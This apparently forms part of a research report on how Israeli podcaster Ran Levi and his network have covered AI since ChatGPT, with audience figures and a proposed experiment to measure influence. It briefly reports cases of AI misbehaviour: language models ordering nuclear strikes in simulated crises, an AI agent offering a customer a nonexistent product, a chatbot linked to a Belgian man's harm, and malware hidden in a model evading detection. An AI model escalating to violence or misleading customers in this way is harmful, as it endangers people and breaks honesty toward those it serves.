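Neither the therapist chatbots nor the delusions involved a hacker. Both of Levi's episodes are mostly about *misuse*, meaning harm by people who use AI for bad ends. They contain very little about *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend, or about *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop such a system.

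Levi comes close to these subjects several times. In August he promises to show how the technology "might well turn against us", but in nearly every case that follows, a person turns it against others. The exception is the Belgian man's chatbot, which Levi could have used to explain how a program can do harm that nobody wanted. Instead he goes straight to Canham's nightmare scenario, which involves an attacker. In September he imagines AIs fighting each other while humans barely notice, but he doesn't ask who could stop them. He also assumes that the "good" AI will do what the defenders want.

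There is a fair case for focusing on misuse. Malicious Life covers the history of cybersecurity, which is largely a history of people attacking other people's computers, and Levi's guests know that subject. Misuse was also the right thing to warn about, given what the NCSC and FBI reported in 2026. A 30-minute episode that also covered misalignment might have explained neither properly.

But Levi called the August episode *Is Generative AI Dangerous?*, which is a much wider question than whether hackers can use it. A listener could reasonably conclude that AI is safe as long as criminals stay away from it, but a system can also do harm without them. The show had taken a wider view in its earlier episode on Tay, which covered a prejudice that no attacker had caused. Levi should have told listeners that he was leaving out misalignment, even if he didn't need to cover it at length.

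### The sponsor's interest

Cybereason pays for Malicious Life and may have influenced this focus. The company advertises antivirus software and detection tools, which people are more likely to buy if they worry about hackers than if they worry about misalignment.

The two scripts don't read like advertisements for Cybereason, though. Its staff, including its security chief, Israel Barak, have appeared on other episodes, but none of the guests on the AI episodes comes from the company. Levi reports in August that detection engines missed the software hidden in a model, and says in September that AI's potential to disrupt cyberspace is far greater than any solution so far. Neither remark does much to help a company that sells detection. The show's subject is enough to explain the focus on attackers, and nothing in the scripts suggests that the company interfered.

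Levi also names the company in the August introduction, so listeners know whose show it is. The host of Darknet Diaries, another hacking podcast, went further in one episode, telling listeners that it existed only because Cybereason had sponsored it. Levi also has commercial ties to the AI industry, since PodIl lists PI Media as the author of a Hebrew podcast for Intel's AI solutions group. He therefore has at least one reason to speak well of AI, as well as a reason to warn about it.

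### After September 2023

Levi doesn't seem to have revised any of these 2023 claims on Malicious Life. The show's next episodes, up to mid-November 2023, covered subjects such as ransomware payments and the spyware company NSO. Cybereason's *Malicious Life* lists another 25 episodes from February to December 2024, on subjects from Kevin Mitnick to food-stamp fraud. None has AI in its title, though Levi may well have mentioned it in some of them.

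## Hebrew programmes, audience and influence in Israel since ChatGPT

Levi is best known in Israel for Making History, so if he has changed how Israelis think about AI, he has probably done it in Hebrew. His Hebrew work is also the hardest part of his work on AI to document. No Hebrew episode, article, lecture or interview of his on the subject since November 2022 has been found with even a date and a description. He may well have made several, because AI is hard to avoid on a science and technology show, but it is not known what he asked, whom he invited or how worried he sounded.

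The English episodes are a poor guide to how Levi explains AI on Making History. Levi made them with Nelson for a show about hackers, and their guests were mostly people who study attacks. Making History covers subjects from quantum mechanics to air battles, so he could have approached AI very differently there.

Levi still seems to put the story before the technology. On 8 April 2026 the network's combined feed, עושים היסטוריה, carried an episode signed "Ran" about an Israeli squadron in the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Its description opens with a British air force joke that you don't have to be mad to be a pilot, but it helps. It then mentions the technology, which pilots and engineers from the arms company Rafael improvised during the fighting.

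The feed lists ten episodes between 23 March and 10 April. Two are about AI, and people other than Levi present both. The network therefore covers AI without him, but the period is far too short to show that he avoids the subject.

### AI on the network without Levi

Levi's podcast and the network around it are both called Making History, and PI Media, which he co-founded, also makes podcasts for other organisations. A publisher can release a programme without writing it or agreeing with it, so the network's other programmes and the podcasts made for other organisations are weak evidence of Levi's own views.

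PI Media's podcast for Intel started on 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Its contact address on PodIl includes the name Ran, but nothing identifies Levi as the presenter. In its seven episodes, which ran until June 2023, Intel's staff mostly discussed their own work, such as managing more than a thousand AI models where mistakes could be very expensive. One episode covered a talk by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, about where the field should go next.

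The last episode begins with Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* and moves to a chip factory that runs with almost no human labour. According to the description, using AI there carries considerable risk because every recommendation has large financial consequences. Levi's two English episodes that year did not cover this ordinary kind of danger, in which a system makes a mistake without any hacker being involved.

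Amit Ben Dor's episode of 5 April 2026 covers a newer form of the same kind of danger, in which a company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for people, offers a customer a product that doesn't exist. Ben Dor and the guest, Almog Baku, discuss how to trace such an error to its cause and how to test an agent for other errors. Their advice is for people who build agents, whereas Levi usually explains technology to people who will never build it.

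The network's most sustained treatment of technology and society is Osim Technologia ("Making Technology"), presented by Yuval Dror, a lecturer and author who studies the sociology of technology. The programme began in May 2019 and has 189 episodes, according to Pod Engine's *עושים טכנולוגיה*. Much like Levi, Dror combines research, history and human stories, but he is more interested in what a technology does to society than in how it works.

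His episode of 30 March 2026 is called "How about a global thermonuclear war?", apparently a nod to the 1983 film *WarGames*. It starts with the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over whether a private company should impose limits on military use beyond those set by Congress. Dror thinks this argument has obscured the more basic question of whether armies should put large language models into systems that make life-and-death decisions at all.

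His evidence comes from two studies, one by American researchers in 2024 and one by Kenneth Payne in 2026. In both, language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. The models would order nuclear strikes, in some cases as a first move. The episode's description calls the results horrifying.

These results are certainly a reason not to connect such a model to a real command system, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if somebody did. This is because a model playing a leader in a game is continuing a fictional scenario, and different instructions might produce different moves. The description adds that the models have "no problem" with using nuclear weapons, which makes them sound callous, much as the Tay script made a chatbot sound corrupted. Dror may well qualify this in the episode.

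Still, Dror asks what happens when a legitimate institution trusts a model with a decision it shouldn't make, a question Levi didn't ask in English.

Three weeks earlier, Osim Technologia had released a bonus episode on "cognitive collapse" from Dror's other podcast, *Perfect Storm*. Its description calls AI the most revolutionary technology since printing. It says trillions of dollars have been invested in AI because whoever builds *artificial general intelligence* (AI that can handle any task a person can) stands to become wealthy. The description also says AI could improve everyone's life, but calls it "the ultimate agent of chaos". Pod Engine lists Dror, not the network, as the publisher of *Perfect Storm*, so this episode is even further from Levi's own work.

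PI Media has also published Haya AI, roughly "There Was AI", which Podstatus' *היה AI* describes as a podcast about historical scandals with AI-written scenes. Rodia Kozlovsky and Yuval Binder host the show, which had eight episodes by February 2026. They joke that they are definitely not an example of how to use AI responsibly.

This is almost the opposite of how Levi works. He builds his stories from real events, while a language model can write a villain's lines in seconds, whether or not anyone ever said them. The hosts are open about this and list the show under comedy as well as education. But a listener who remembers a good line a month later may not remember where it came from, and listeners would learn more about AI if the hosts pointed out what the model had made up.

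### How large the audience is

Levi told Miklosz in 2016 that he used to be happy with 200 or 300 downloads and now had 50,000 to 100,000 per episode. Making History's total downloads passed 15 million by July 2022 and, according to his biography on the Malicious Life website, 16 million by November 2023.

Downloads could have risen by anywhere from almost zero to almost two million in the sixteen months between the last two figures, because "over 15 million" could mean anything up to 16 million and "over 16 million" anything up to 17 million. Using exactly 15 and 16 million gives a rise of one million, which is about 62,500 a month, or nearly 7 per cent overall.

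The download figures show no sign of a ChatGPT effect. The show took about fifteen years to reach its first 15 million downloads, an average of about 83,000 a month. The later rate looks slower, but rounding alone could account for the difference. ChatGPT came out about four months into the later period, so some of the new downloads came before it.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with the 2016 figure. At 50,000 to 100,000 downloads per episode, ten to twenty episodes would reach a million downloads, even without counting downloads of older episodes. That would be normal if Levi released about one episode a month. If he released them more often, either the audience per episode had shrunk or he had counted differently in 2016.

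Downloads don't measure how many people listen. Someone who listens to 50 episodes can account for 50 downloads, and many apps fetch new episodes automatically, whether or not anyone plays them. But a teacher can also play one download to a whole class. The total goes back to 2007 and covers every subject, so it could include millions of downloads of episodes about wars and inventions and very few about AI. All these figures come from Levi or his show's publicity. That is no reason to think them false, but an outsider can't check how he arrived at them.

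Podstatus' *Apple Podcasts Charts*, a source outside the network, ranked a network show, Osim Psychologia ("Making Psychology"), first among history podcasts in Israel in January 2025, ahead of the British hit *The Rest Is History*. Two more of the network's shows were at 22 and 33, and PI Media had shows at 79 and 118, the first of them for Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial.

Making History doesn't appear among the named shows on that chart of 250. This is probably weak evidence about Levi's popularity, because the chart depends heavily on how publishers categorise their programmes. The top show on this history chart is about psychology. By March 2026 none of the network's shows was in the top seven of the same category, *היסטוריה* (history), on Apple Podcasts' own site. A show can drop out because its audience shrank or because its publisher moved it to another category. Neither chart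 gives listener numbers or is specific to AI.

### Why influence is hard to show

Levi competes with many others who explain AI to Israelis. The Davidson Institute, which teaches science to the public, published a long article on the origins of AI on 30 March 2023, for readers overwhelmed by daily news about the technology. The article's historical approach is similar to Levi's.

On Dror Globerman's Army Radio programme, Eran Toch of Tel Aviv University discussed how politicians could use AI, for better or worse, according to the university's *Radio interview about AI, political representation, and deep fakes*. On 102FM, he told the singer Gidi Gov and Adi Lerner how he had stopped worrying about ChatGPT and learned to love it, according to the university's *Interview at 102FM with Gidi Gov about ChatGPT*.

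Some Hebrew podcasts are entirely about AI. Roi and Eran, the hosts of PodcastAI's *מי אמר AI* ("Who Said AI"), had made twelve episodes by May 2025, most about half an hour long. They explained AI vocabulary and how to create programs without knowing how to code. The title of an episode on disappearing jobs, released around Passover, changed the holiday's phrase "from slavery to freedom" to "from slavery to unemployment". Someone who wanted to use AI at work would probably have learned more from this podcast than from a story about a hacker.

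An Israeli who understands AI better than in 2022 may have learned from any of these programmes, from the news or from using ChatGPT. Opinion polls can't separate these causes. Organisations such as the Pew Research Center and the Israel Democracy Institute can ask Israelis whether AI makes them hopeful or anxious, and can repeat the question to track changes. But they couldn't tell from a change what had caused it, and the average could stay the same even if individual views had shifted in opposite directions.

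A national poll would also be too imprecise to detect one podcast's influence, even if Levi had a real effect on his listeners. If an episode of Making History reached 100,000 different people, the top of Levi's 2016 range, and all of them lived in Israel, they would be about 1 per cent of a population of roughly ten million. Even if they all changed their minds in the same direction, the national result would move by a point or slightly more, while a typical poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points.

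Comparing his listeners with everyone else wouldn't solve the problem, because people who choose a 45-minute programme about science are probably already more interested in technology and may have known more about AI before Levi mentioned it.

An experiment would give much better evidence. Researchers could recruit a thousand Hebrew speakers who don't follow the show and randomly assign half to hear an episode of his on AI, if he has made one, and half to hear his episode on the 1973 squadron. Both groups would answer the same questions afterwards and again two months later. With random assignment, a large difference between the groups would very likely come from the episode. With 500 people in each group, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

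The questions should test understanding separately from opinion, because a listener could understand AI much better without becoming more or less afraid of it. The researchers should also look for mistaken beliefs that a good story can create, such as the belief that every chatbot learns from its users as Tay did.

Such an experiment would show how an episode can affect someone who hears all of it, but real listeners can switch off after five minutes. PI Media could help by publishing how many people start and finish each AI episode. If a teacher built a lesson around an episode, or a member of parliament cited one in a debate, that would be good evidence of indirect influence, since Levi could then reach people who have never downloaded his show.
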